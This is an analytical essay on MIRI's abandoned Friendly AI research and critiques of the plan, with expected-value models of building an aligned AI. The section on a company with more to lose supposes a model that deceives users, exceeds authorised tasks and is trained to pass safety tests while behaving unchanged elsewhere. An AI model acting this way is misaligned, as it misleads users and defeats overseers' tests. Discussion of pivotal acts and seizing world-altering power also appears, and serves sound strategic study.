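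MIRI made this work "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results stayed inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them. Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor as executive director, explained the risk with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for every number, so users know how large the rounding error might be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but people relied on it to develop machine learning that can. Soares thought MIRI should widely publish discoveries that were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing ones like probability theory might speed up dangerous AI. He did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind MIRI's discoveries would be.

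Dai had given much the same warning in 2012, that people could not tell safe problems from dangerous ones beforehand, and MIRI now acted on it. Soares added that researchers had been holding back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

The policy made some of Dai's other fears more serious, partly because an overconfident team needs outside critics and MIRI had decided to do without most of them. MIRI expected to get less scientific feedback from outsiders, to find recruiting harder, and to give donors less evidence about whether its work deserved support, but it judged that the gain in speed would outweigh these drawbacks.

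Soares was too hopeful about the research. He wrote in November 2018 that none of the team expected it "to die soon", and that some hoped it might eventually open a way to all the basic problems of alignment. A year later MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The 2018 forecast is weak evidence about the team's judgment in general, because it is only one forecast and came from a post also meant to recruit engineers.

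MIRI did stop, though, while it was still growing. Its yearly spending had risen from about $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, when it received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. In the post that announced the failure, MIRI told supporters that it would hold no formal fundraiser that winter and would make its case when its plans were more solid. Some staff left for different work, while others stayed and tried to rescue the research. If sunk costs had been driving MIRI's decisions, it could easily have asked supporters for two more years instead.

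Soares stopped because he thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. He did not describe a promising design that had failed a safety test. MIRI kept looking for another project that could influence how people built the first AGI.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 on that search. Its strategy update explained that in 2023 it moved its main effort to policy and communication. Its hope for a technical solution in time had fallen further, while the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless people. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change its "new top priority". MIRI still supported some technical research. It now considers an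 extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspend research on the most advanced AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further than the organisation. According to a note in the strategy update, both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, but should first enhance human minds and then let the smarter people work on the problem. Dai had been urging the Institute to explore that route since 2004.

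Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the turn to policy. Lisa Thiergart wrote in the same update that she thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. A reader made a more basic objection, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. On this view, MIRI's failure is only weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. That seems right, especially since Soares could not say why the research had failed.

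### Dai's case against the plan

The usual defence of the old plan is that nobody could have known in 2013 how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it was easy. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, which he posted in November 2025, Dai gave five reasons why the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy:

1. MIRI was relying on new or controversial philosophy, including its own metaethics.
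2. A small team could not find all the hidden safety problems, so it could never be confident enough to switch the AI on. A cautious team would refuse, which made the plan pointless, and a team that went ahead would be reckless.
3. If everything else had worked, a small group would at some point have had the power to change or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
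5. The plan predictably inspired others, such as the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. It also made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money.

He admitted that the idea of "illegible" problems, which leaders overlook or don't understand, was new. But people had already warned in 2013 that a small team could miss hidden traps.

His second reason is the strongest against building, but it applies less to research. A cautious team that never switches anything on may still learn something that changes its plans. MIRI's leaders lost hope in a technical solution partly because their own attempt had failed, and this loss of hope helped persuade them to work for a halt. Muehlhauser had said in 2013 that technical work would teach such strategic lessons. MIRI took about seven more years to learn this one, and Dai had reached a similar conclusion without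 doing the research.

A commenter who had entered the field after reading Yudkowsky's work around 2011 thought the concerns about power and trust were very serious but not always decisive. He would probably want a team to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked it three or four times, and had found a sane and moral way to govern its use. Dai asked how its use would be governed, since he had never seen such a process written down. Dai also thought a small team working fast and in secret could not check its own design well enough. He would be less worried if thousands of leading researchers had examined the design over years or decades, as cryptographers do with their standards.

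The commenter thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to do it anyway, a team with a safe design might be right to get there first. Dai said he would have been more forgiving if MIRI had said at the time that nobody should build AGI. He wouldn't endorse the case for getting there first, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless. His objection is hard to answer, because every team in a race can reason the same way about its rivals, and then all of them would continue.

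### Whether MIRI meant to build it

Dai's third and fourth reasons depend on MIRI itself having intended to build the AI. Dai originally described a plan to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world" to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected, and Dai changed the wording to "world-altering".

Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years. As he understood it, their plan had always been to make technical progress on alignment, build a public research field and help important decision-makers think more sanely. He could not rule out that MIRI had also meant to build an AI during its years of closed research. But he saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and telling people who were going to build a powerful AI anyway that they should use it to prevent a disaster.

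Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, remembered conversations about "pivotal acts", actions large enough to end the danger from rival AI projects. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told the act had to be much bigger. MIRI thought at the time that such an act would require an aligned AGI, and it acknowledged in its writings that a Task AI might tempt the people who controlled it. Taylor agreed that it was unclear how far MIRI meant to carry out a pivotal act itself, and the secrecy made this harder to know.

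The evidence is plain that the Institute intended to build a Friendly AI itself in its early years. Another participant quoted a video, online by 2011, in which Yudkowsky said the Institute's founding idea was that somebody had to build a Friendly AI, and "'Someone' is us." He described his own job as working out how to build one and then building it. Taylor also found a passage according to which Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating Friendly AI.

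The later evidence conflicts. Bensinger wrote that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". He said the steps in the 2017 appeal described how the world might reach a good outcome, and that MIRI was working only on the last of them. The appeal itself mentioned sharing insights with leading developers. But Dai recalled Taylor telling him, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Dai suspected that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky, who had the most influence, was also the keenest on building.

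That would explain why Habryka and Taylor, who both knew the organisation well, had such different impressions. Dai's criticism is fair for the plan he argued against up to 2013, but less certain for later years, when MIRI may have expected somebody else to build the AI. It is just as uncertain whether MIRI's members gave up an intention to build it, because it isn't clear how many of them still had one.

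### A stop or a miss

Shulman had predicted that a small team would abandon any design it could not show to be safe, and Habryka thought this had "born out pretty well". In his reading, MIRI did its confidential research, perhaps partly to build an aligned AI, realised this wasn't going to work and changed course. He admitted that the alternatives many people had argued against, such as raising human intelligence, now looked like much better bets. But he did not think Yudkowsky had been very confident in the original plan. Yudkowsky had once written that he did not strongly believe Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might "switch jobs" if somebody found a better technique.

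Dai was not reassured. He thought people were lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas for a Friendly AI or a safe Task AI "fell wide of the mark". If they had almost worked, he thought MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world. He respected Yudkowsky's ability to change his mind and thought he was better at it than at least 99% of people. But the changes sometimes took years, and Dai thought the new position was often seriously wrong too.

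The two readings are compatible, because almost any team would eventually drop a project that produces nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives a 50% chance that a team is disciplined enough to refuse to switch on an unsafe machine. If a disciplined team has a 95% chance of abandoning a fruitless project and an undisciplined one has an 80% chance, seeing the team abandon it raises the observer's estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If the machine were nearly finished, and a disciplined team had a 90% chance of refusing to switch it on and an undisciplined one had a 20% chance, a refusal would raise the estimate from 50% to about 82%. MIRI's decision in 2020 was much closer to the first case.

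The leaders' move away from research is some evidence against the fear that sunk costs would keep them doing it. It is weaker evidence against attachment to a role, because they could still be the people trying to save the world from AI, now by persuading governments. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* in March 2023 was the magazine's most visited page for a week. An ordinary researcher who had to find another job probably gave up more.

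No splinter group is publicly known to have taken MIRI's secret research and tried to build an AI with it. Dai had expected such a group to start with a large lead, but MIRI's leaders thought the research had failed, which would have given a group little reason to leave. Most of the results remain private, so outsiders can't judge how useful they would have been to a rival.

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later took up theoretical work of the kind MIRI used to do, defended the plan on other grounds. In a long retrospective on the field, he praised the early LessWrong community for its clarity of thought. Dai replied that this supposed clarity had included a plan to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. Ngo answered that it seemed crucial that the plan "failed gracefully". MIRI had set out to understand agents before building one,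 rather than spend a lot of money and computing power on systems it didn't understand. When the theory failed, nobody had a dangerous machine. If it had succeeded, Ngo thought MIRI would have understood its situation much better before making the next decision.

This is a real advantage of working on theory first, which the companies training ever larger models don't have. A mathematician who had contributed to MIRI's early theory thought it had little connection with the AIs that companies are now developing, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". That is some evidence that the theory was harmless, and also that it has been useless so far. But failure is harmless only if the researchers recognize it. A team that wrongly believes its theory is complete will go on to build the AI. MIRI never got far enough to make that mistake, so we can't tell from its history whether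 it would have.

### The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI

A team that stops may still do harm by persuading others to start. Shane Legg first heard about AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to an article Dai cited. Ten years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, and Yudkowsky introduced him and another founder, Demis Hassabis, to the investor Peter Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quoted, reports that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot" to Thiel, who had known him for about six years. Mallaby also found that Luke Nosek, another partner at Thiel's firm, was the driving force behind its first investment in DeepMind.

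Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Dai had conflated MIRI's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with its decision to talk loudly about superhuman AI and its dangers. MIRI could have done either without the other. Byrnes doubted that the attempt to build had sped up the race much. He would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind partly because he expected MIRI to succeed and wanted to beat it. Because DeepMind took a very different technical approach, Byrnes guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful.

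Byrnes thought the publicity was more likely to have brought dangerous AI closer, but it had also helped to create the field that studies how to make AI safe. He had mixed feelings about the publicity but leaned towards telling people when their lives are at risk. He also pointed out that in 2004 Dai had recommended more publicity about the dangers.

His distinction weakens Dai's fifth reason considerably. The 2000 talk doesn't fit the charge, because Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was dangerous and wanted to build it as fast as possible. The introduction to Thiel is harder to excuse. It directly helped a company that meant to build AGI, and was neither an attempt to build a Friendly AI nor a public warning. Dai had been unable to find out why Yudkowsky made the introduction. Since Nosek mattered more to the investment, DeepMind might have found the money without it.

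The warnings are the main link to OpenAI. According to Ngo, Elon Musk and Sam Altman responded to concerns about AGI by launching a company to build it. Altman had written to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Ngo calls this kind of reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope", where people decide that an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and then contribute a great deal to it.

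Altman's argument resembles the one for Friendly AI, which also began from the claim that somebody would build a superhuman AI and that the wrong people might do it first. He could have copied MIRI's reasons without fearing that MIRI would succeed, and Byrnes's distinction leaves out this kind of influence. But Altman could easily have thought of the argument himself, since people have often justified building a weapon by pointing to a rival, as they did with the atomic bomb.

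Some of the help for OpenAI came from people who had criticised MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky directed the money for AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat, and gave MIRI $3.75 million. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but a later press report said it had received $133 million in donations. Ngo calculated from this that Open Philanthropy had provided more than 20% of the donations. He blamed MIRI much less for its early contacts with rich investors. One of his readers thought Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI had made the world's situation much worse, but MIRI's research had not.

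Another reader's simpler explanation was that anyone who draws attention to AGI will cause some people to race towards it, because they don't believe the warning or because they think they can do more good if they are in the lead. MIRI and its critics may therefore not have had a much better option. If this is right, the danger comes from convincing people that superhuman AI is possible and important, which even someone who only wants to study the design has to do to get funding.

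Dai had less evidence for the claim that the plan drew attention and money away from people who wanted a pause. A commenter asked him for examples. The closest example in the discussion was about another alternative, intelligence amplification. A participant who wanted more people and money to go into that field recalled being told that MIRI was surely working on it already, which wasn't true.

### A team with more to lose

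MIRI gave up research that had produced nothing it could sell. A company with a product almost ready to sell would usually have more to lose by stopping. Such a company might be about to release a new model when its safety staff find that the model deceives users and goes beyond the tasks they have authorised. The company might then hold the model back and, a few weeks later, release a newer version that has passed the tests.

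In some ways this would be a harder test of discipline than MIRI faced, because the company would have acted on a bad result despite having a nearly finished model, a release date and competitors. It would also have a working system, which the Friendly AI team would have lacked, and its staff could test that system for specific faults before the public used it. The safety staff would have a reason to report those faults, because finding them would be their job.

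But the company would not have stopped building. Its researchers would keep their jobs and their standing, and could probably apply much of what they had learned from the first model to the second. Holding back a deceptive product might even be good business, since customers don't want an AI that misleads them or goes beyond its instructions.

A company that rightly rejects a model and replaces it within weeks also has to be sure that it has removed the fault before going ahead with the new version. Suppose its tests catch an unsafe model 80% of the time, and it submits three unsafe versions in a row. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The developers may also have trained the new version to behave well only in the tests, leaving its behavior elsewhere unchanged.

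Dai's hardest case was a team that has almost finished its machine and then learns it should give up for good. Even the imagined company doesn't face this case, because it only postpones its machine and keeps its approach. MIRI did give up an approach, but it had not yet built a machine, and its leaders still had other important work to do.

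## How to weigh study against the alternatives

Nobody has yet seen a team permanently abandon a nearly finished superhuman AI, so anyone deciding whether a Friendly AI design is worth studying has to guess how well the team would judge it and whether everyone would accept the verdict. These guesses can be added to the earlier example, in which a perfect and free study was worth 20 points.

### What an imperfect team does to the total

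The larger example needs seven quantities:

- p, the chance that the design works
- t, the chance that the team approves the design if it works
- f, the chance that the team approves the design if it doesn't work
- s, the chance that a splinter group builds the design after the team rejects it
- G, the gain from a working Friendly AI
- L, the loss from a failed one
- c, the cost of leaks and lost time

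Compared with giving up at once, the expected value of the study is:

p·t·G − (1 − p)·f·L + s·[p(1 − t)G − (1 − p)(1 − f)L] − c

The bracket covers designs the team rejects. A few of them would have worked, so a splinter group that built one of those would do good by accident.

Suppose a design has a 20% chance of working, and the team approves 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. A splinter group builds one in five of the rejected designs anyway. A working AI gains 100 points, a failed one loses 50, and leaks do no harm. The study's expected value is then 18 − 4 + 0.2 × (2 − 36) = +7.2 points. If a failed AI loses 500 points instead, the expected value is 18 − 40 + 0.2 × (2 − 360) = −93.6 points.

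A perfect team would score 20 in both cases, because it would never build a bad design. The size of the possible disaster matters only because people make mistakes or ignore verdicts. Here the team builds a bad design in 8% of cases and a splinter group builds one in another 14%, for a total of about 22%. The study does more harm than good once the loss from a failure exceeds about 82 points.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

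| Assumption changed | Value if a failure loses 50 | Value if a failure loses 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +7.2 | −93.6 |
| No splinter group ever forms | +14 | −22 |
| The team never approves a bad design | +10.4 | −61.6 |
| The team approves 60% of bad designs | −8.8 | −253.6 |
| The team rejects half of the good designs | +0.8 | −100 |
| The design has a 2% chance of working | −11.9 | −135.4 |

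The 60% row describes the overconfident team from earlier, which catches only 40% of fatal flaws. When a failure would do great harm, the good designs lost to extra caution matter little by comparison. A strict team that approves only half of the good designs and 1% of the bad ones scores +6 even with a loss of 500, provided that no splinter group forms. The strict team scores −71 if a splinter group still ignores one rejection in five, so high standards inside the team are of little use when people who disagree with them can leave and build the rejected designs.

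The participants disagreed about almost every term. Christiano thought p was higher than Dai did, because he doubted that a good outcome required solving hard philosophical problems. Dai feared that Yudkowsky's confidence made f high and that MIRI's recruiting made s high, while Shulman expected a well-chosen team to keep f low. Two of the terms are also correlated. If nobody can check the philosophical answers in a design, the design is less likely to work and the team is less likely to notice if it fails.

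### Losing sooner and losing for good

Nesov was willing to raise the risk of a disaster in the near future if research made it more likely that someone would eventually build a Friendly AI. He had estimated the chance that nobody ever would at about 97% without early research and 95% with it.

Someone at MIRI later defended its research to Dai in a similar way, arguing that the world was heading for an Unfriendly AI almost regardless, so research that helped careless builders mostly hastened a bad outcome and seldom caused one that would otherwise have been avoided. On this view, it would be better to have 10 years, all spent on solid foundations, than 20 years in which developers piled up hacks for 19 and spent the last one patching them.

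Whether that is worthwhile depends on whose future counts. Suppose, using Nesov's percentages and invented dates, that research brings the disaster forward from 30 years away to 20. Someone who would otherwise live another 40 years can then expect about 21 more years instead of 30, which is a large loss. For humanity as a whole, the extra two percentage points of chance of success are worth the ten lost years if success would give it more than about 500 further years. Nesov was thinking about the very long future, so he could accept a loss that most living people would refuse.

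Dai objects that the research leaves less time for other routes to a good outcome, and c should include this effect. In the example, each percentage point that the study takes off the chance of success by another route lowers the +7.2 by one point, so a reduction of 7.2 points would cancel it.

The formula also treats giving up as harmless, although a rival may cause a disaster anyway. Let q be the chance that a rival causes a disaster worth −50 if neither the team nor a splinter group builds anything. A working Friendly AI then also prevents the rival's disaster, and a failed one causes its own disaster instead of the rival's.

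| Chance of a rival's disaster (q) | Failed Friendly AI loses 50 | Failed Friendly AI loses 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +7.2 | −93.6 |
| 50% | +17.4 | −83.4 |
| 90% | +25.6 | −75.2 |

The more likely other developers are to cause a disaster, the stronger the case for studying Friendly AI design, but only if a failed Friendly AI would be about as bad as what a rival would build. If it would be ten times worse, even the certainty of a disaster from a rival would not justify the study.

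### Failures worse than indifference

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls an almost-Friendly AI a near miss. A near miss may fill the universe with minds that can suffer, because its makers taught it to value minds. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to create such minds.

In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI contains a perfect description of what people value, but a cosmic ray reverses the sign, so the AI works to produce what they most hate. In a slightly more realistic example, an AI tries to create as many happy creatures as possible but misunderstands happiness, and produces vast numbers of minds with severe depression or schizophrenia. These minds would suffer far less intensely than the victims of a reversed goal, because the AI would not be trying to cause suffering.

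People do make sign errors. Tomasik recalls that in 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to call an email from hackers "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". A meaningless reply would have done no damage. OpenAI researchers reported a closer case in 2019, when a coding mistake reversed the reward for a language model they were training on human preferences. They had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that while the researchers were asleep. The system was weak and the fault was easy to correct, but the case shows that a detailed account of what people dislike can become what a system is optimized to produce.

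Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as alignment research increases. Without research, nobody tries to give the AI human values, so it cannot narrowly miss them, and with perfect research the attempt succeeds. Whether a little more research helps depends on whether the risk has already peaked, which nobody knows. Muehlhauser hoped technical work would answer this question.

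To someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, the possible harm looks especially large compared with the possible benefit. Suppose the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering it physically could. Removing all of it would then prevent far less suffering than a reversed goal could add, so trying to give an AI this concern would do more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal were above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether it is right. He also doubts that near misses are the worst AIs overall. A near miss might at least avoid extreme agony, while a paperclip maker could run simulations full of such agony if they helped to make paperclips.

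Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor similarly argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that risks of astronomical suffering are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. A draft post, *The AI design space near the FAI*, adds that an AI may discover physics in which the moral ideas its builders gave it no longer make sense, and that if it treats humans as special, it will drag them through the resulting crisis.

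In the discussion of Muehlhauser's series, one participant concluded that it would be safer to build a paperclip maker on purpose. Dai answered that this could also go wrong, because the AI might fight an alien civilisation, create descendants that can suffer, or torture people because it believes someone running a simulation will otherwise stop it from making paperclips. Guaranteeing that it caused no suffering would require solving many of the same problems as building a Friendly AI.

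Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* proposes keeping any AI far from designs that could produce a fate worse than death. An AI that contains a full description of human values, V, is only a minus sign away from one that pursues −V. As a precaution, its designers might tell it that the worst possible event is a particular meaningless string appearing on paper. A reversed AI would then fill the universe with that harmless string. But a self-modifying AI would probably delete the instruction from its successor, since nobody would have reason to produce the string if the AI were not trying to avoid it.

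Arbital therefore recommends that an early Task AI never learn human values in full, especially what people consider worse than death. Such an AI could still kill everyone, but a simple error would not direct it towards torture. One reader objected that it would also be indifferent between death and torture if circumstances forced a choice. Another could not see how an AI would learn what people want without also learning what they dread. In its strict form, the rule already looks impossible to apply to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing about pain and cruelty.

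Near misses can dominate the calculation even if they are rare. If an ordinary failure loses 50 points and a near miss loses 5,000, the study in the example becomes harmful once about one failure in 150 is a near miss. Nobody has good enough evidence to say whether the real proportion is higher or lower. The decision therefore depends heavily on a guess, unless the team can choose a design, such as a limited Task AI, whose failures are less likely to be near misses.

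### How much a step speeds up safety

In the discussion of *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Christiano suggested comparing how much a step brings forward serious work on safety with how much it brings forward AI itself, which avoids having to estimate the value of the whole future. He would call the step a clear win if it sped up safety work ten times as much as AI, and would tentatively favour it at twice as much. He had earlier thought 1.1 times would be a big win, but a very short discussion with Shulman persuaded him to require a higher ratio.

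Suppose serious safety work would otherwise begin in 2035 and superhuman AI would arrive in 2045. A step that brings safety work forward by four years and AI by two leaves 12 years for safety instead of 10. But it also leaves two fewer years for other preparation, such as negotiating treaties. That is a reason to want the ratio of years gained on safety to years gained on AI to be well above 1.

In general, if a step brings safety work forward by x years and AI by y years, safety gains x − y years and other preparations lose y. Let a be the value of another year of safety work and b the value of another year of other preparations. The step is worth taking if a(x − y) is greater than b·y, which means:

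x / y > 1 + b / a

The ratio to consider is how many years earlier safety work starts, divided by how many years earlier AI arrives. Someone who values a year of safety work and a year of other preparations equally should set the threshold at 2. Someone who accepts 1.1 must value safety work ten times as highly as other preparations, and someone who insists on 10 must value other preparations nine times as highly as safety work. In MIRI's comparison, safety work starts 19 years earlier and AI arrives 10 years earlier, so the ratio is 1.9, just below the level that Christiano tentatively favoured.

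Christiano understood Dai to think that no ratio would be high enough. Dai said that this wasn't his argument. He still worried that less careful people would not wait for the safety work, and he thought only a single worldwide authority could make them wait. But if careful people lose the race anyway, extra years of safety work are worth very little to them. That makes *a* small and the required ratio enormous, so Christiano's reading was nearly right in practice.

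Christiano answered that a world authority and slower progress would make any dangerous technology easier to handle, including the early explosives. He was right that Dai had not shown that nothing else could work, but Christiano's own test is hard to apply because people rarely know either number in its ratio. For example, the ratio for learning from human preferences depends on how soon somebody else would have found the method.

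### Raising human intelligence first

Dai's preferred alternative was intelligence amplification. He thought cloning or embryo selection could greatly increase the number of people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The world would try to delay all significant AI projects until these children had grown up and could work on Friendliness. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he credited the idea to others, including the novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 had described amplification as one route to superintelligence.

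More intelligent researchers could improve several terms in the formula at once. Suppose they double the chance that the design works to 40%, approve 95% of good designs and only 5% of bad ones, and have a 10% chance of a splinter group. The study is then worth about 34 points instead of 7 if a failure loses 50. If a failure loses 500, the study still has a negative value, but it is −5 instead of −93.6. If a failure loses 50 and a missed opportunity counts as zero, waiting for these researchers is better as long as they have more than about a one in five chance of getting to do the study.

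In 2013, Muehlhauser doubted that people lacked the intelligence to solve Friendly AI. He thought researchers with IQs between 130 and 170 could do it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing anyone. If they failed, he thought it would more likely be because of poor rationality or philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either kept improving with IQ above about 140. One reader replied that he should instead consider how often a team that believes it has a Friendly AI is correct, which might improve a great deal with intelligence even if less able people could eventually find a solution.

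Muehlhauser worried more that everyone would use the new techniques, which would speed up science in general, including AI. Keeping them secret looked very hard. He suggested, only half seriously, that a method with a 10% risk of cancer might attract devoted Friendly AI researchers and hardly anyone else.

Steven Byrnes raised the same worry as his main objection in 2025. He pointed out that the world's existing geniuses have done more to advance Unfriendly AI than Friendly AI. The simplest prediction is that more geniuses would speed up both, bringing the world to the same probably fatal end sooner. Amplification would then have a ratio of about 1 in Christiano's terms, which fails his test.

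Byrnes considered several ways to rescue the idea. One was that the danger may come from people who are intelligent enough to build AI but not quite intelligent enough to see why they shouldn't. He didn't think this matched the people he could observe, among whom intelligence and good judgment about AI seemed largely separate. Another was that amplification might improve the decisions of executives and officials, but there would not be tens of millions of new geniuses in time, and a few thousand would not automatically end up in charge. A third was that parents might select embryos for a truth-seeking personality as well as intelligence. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and Byrnes saw no reason to expect parents to choose the traits that would help with AI.

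These objections are strong against a general increase in intelligence but weaker against a small programme that recruits and educates people for this work, though nobody can decide for a child what they will care about at 25. Timing is the harder problem. Even if the techniques had been ready in 2026, the first researchers selected as embryos would not start work until about 2050. AI is already proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so amplifying intelligence this way depends almost entirely on somebody slowing AI down.

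Public opinion is another obstacle. One participant said that eugenics shocks people's grandmothers and brings no quick benefit to those who pay for it. Another agreed that the public was an obstacle but thought people in the LessWrong community had exaggerated the difficulty, and called their neglect of the field a strategic blunder.

### Security work and a slower pace

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who, like Dai, had designed an early form of digital money, thought talk of an AI's goals was too vague to be useful. He preferred to work on computer security, reasoning that if people's property were as secure as a well-encrypted message, it would not matter how intelligent a hostile program was.

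Dai had once believed something similar. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he recalled that he began writing Crypto++, a widely used encryption library, partly to help protect people from hostile superintelligences. He changed his mind because attackers seemed to have the advantage in every area of security except cryptography. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which are meant to keep computers secure, had introduced vulnerabilities.

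He also came to think that complete security would require solving much the same problem as Friendliness. An AI might leave a man safe inside a fortress but persuade him, with a brilliant but mistaken argument, to replace his goals with its own. To judge whether the man is still secure, we would have to specify what his goals are and which kinds of influence are legitimate. This is a convincing reason not to expect security to replace work on goals. Security is still useful, because better protection for an AI project's files would lower s and c whatever the team decided about its design.

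Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute also thought a Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time, and he wanted people to explore several other approaches. One was an oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions. He thought people could experiment with it, and that it might convince them superintelligence was possible while there was still time to act. Dai thought an oracle could easily lead to an Unfriendly AI but would still be far from a Friendly one. Nesov feared that safety rules for oracles would make it harder to argue that AGI should not be built at all.

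Dai's main recommendation is still to slow AI development, as it was in 2013, because this would give people time to work out the rest. He has become as worried about poor strategic thinking as about poor philosophy. AI systems with better strategic judgment might help, but he warns that they could be even more dangerous than ones that are good at philosophy.

Byrnes's complaint was that Dai had listed the faults of MIRI's old plan without comparing it with another one. He had always thought the argument for the plan was that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. He described his comment as about a quarter devil's advocacy, but the point about comparison holds regardless. A study worth +7.2 is a poor choice if an alternative is worth 30, and even one worth −93.6 is the best choice if all the alternatives are worse.

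He did not think a ban could last, because he believed superintelligence depends more on ideas than on computing power, and people were already finding those ideas. A pause might delay superintelligence by a decade or two, but humanity would then need another plan. An international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be fairer than a private team, but he expected it to make the same philosophical mistakes, miss the same hidden problems and give its leaders the same opportunity to seize power.

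These are good reasons not to rely on a pause forever, but a temporary one could make studying the design safer. A splinter group needs computers, and today's most capable systems need enormous numbers of them, which governments can find and restrict. Suppose a ban lowers the chance that a splinter group builds from 20% to 1%. With a loss of 500, the strict team described earlier then scores about +2 instead of −71. If Byrnes is right that ideas will soon be enough, restrictions on computers will stop working, and the score will fall again.

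### Numbers from pathogen research

Biologists face a similar choice over experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that make dangerous viruses spread more easily. The work might help people recognise and prepare for a natural pandemic, but an escaped virus could also cause a pandemic. Unlike Friendly AI researchers, biologists have a record of accidents to learn from. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites more than 50 accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016. SARS outbreaks began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

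Even with such data, experts have produced very different estimates. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a comparison by Daniel Rozell. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who study epidemics and biosecurity, estimated that each year of this work in a high-containment laboratory carries a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of creating a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 200 expected deaths per laboratory per year, although the published range starts at 2,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1.4 million.

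Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done such experiments on bird flu, used the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions. He concluded that an accident there would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years. His figure is 3 million to 33 million times lower than the range from Lipsitch and Inglesby. Precautions can justify a large reduction, but hardly one that size. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong and the true risk is 0.01% a year, the risk to plan for is about one in a million a year, which is 33,000 times his estimate.

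The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. Klotz and colleagues had counted 14 by 2017 working on highly dangerous bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. If each had the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the chance that at least one caused a pandemic within ten years would be between about 1.4% and 13%. Reviewers who consider only whether each laboratory is safe enough can therefore approve projects whose combined risk is dangerous. The field was also growing, and *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes letters from 22 virologists who wanted to extend the experiments to another strain of bird flu.

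In 2014 the White House paused this kind of research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the National Institutes of Health then hired their firm, Gryphon Scientific, which did not run the experiments, to assess the risks and benefits. The government therefore stopped the work before studying whether it should continue, whereas Friendly AI researchers had proposed to learn whether their work was safe by doing more of it.

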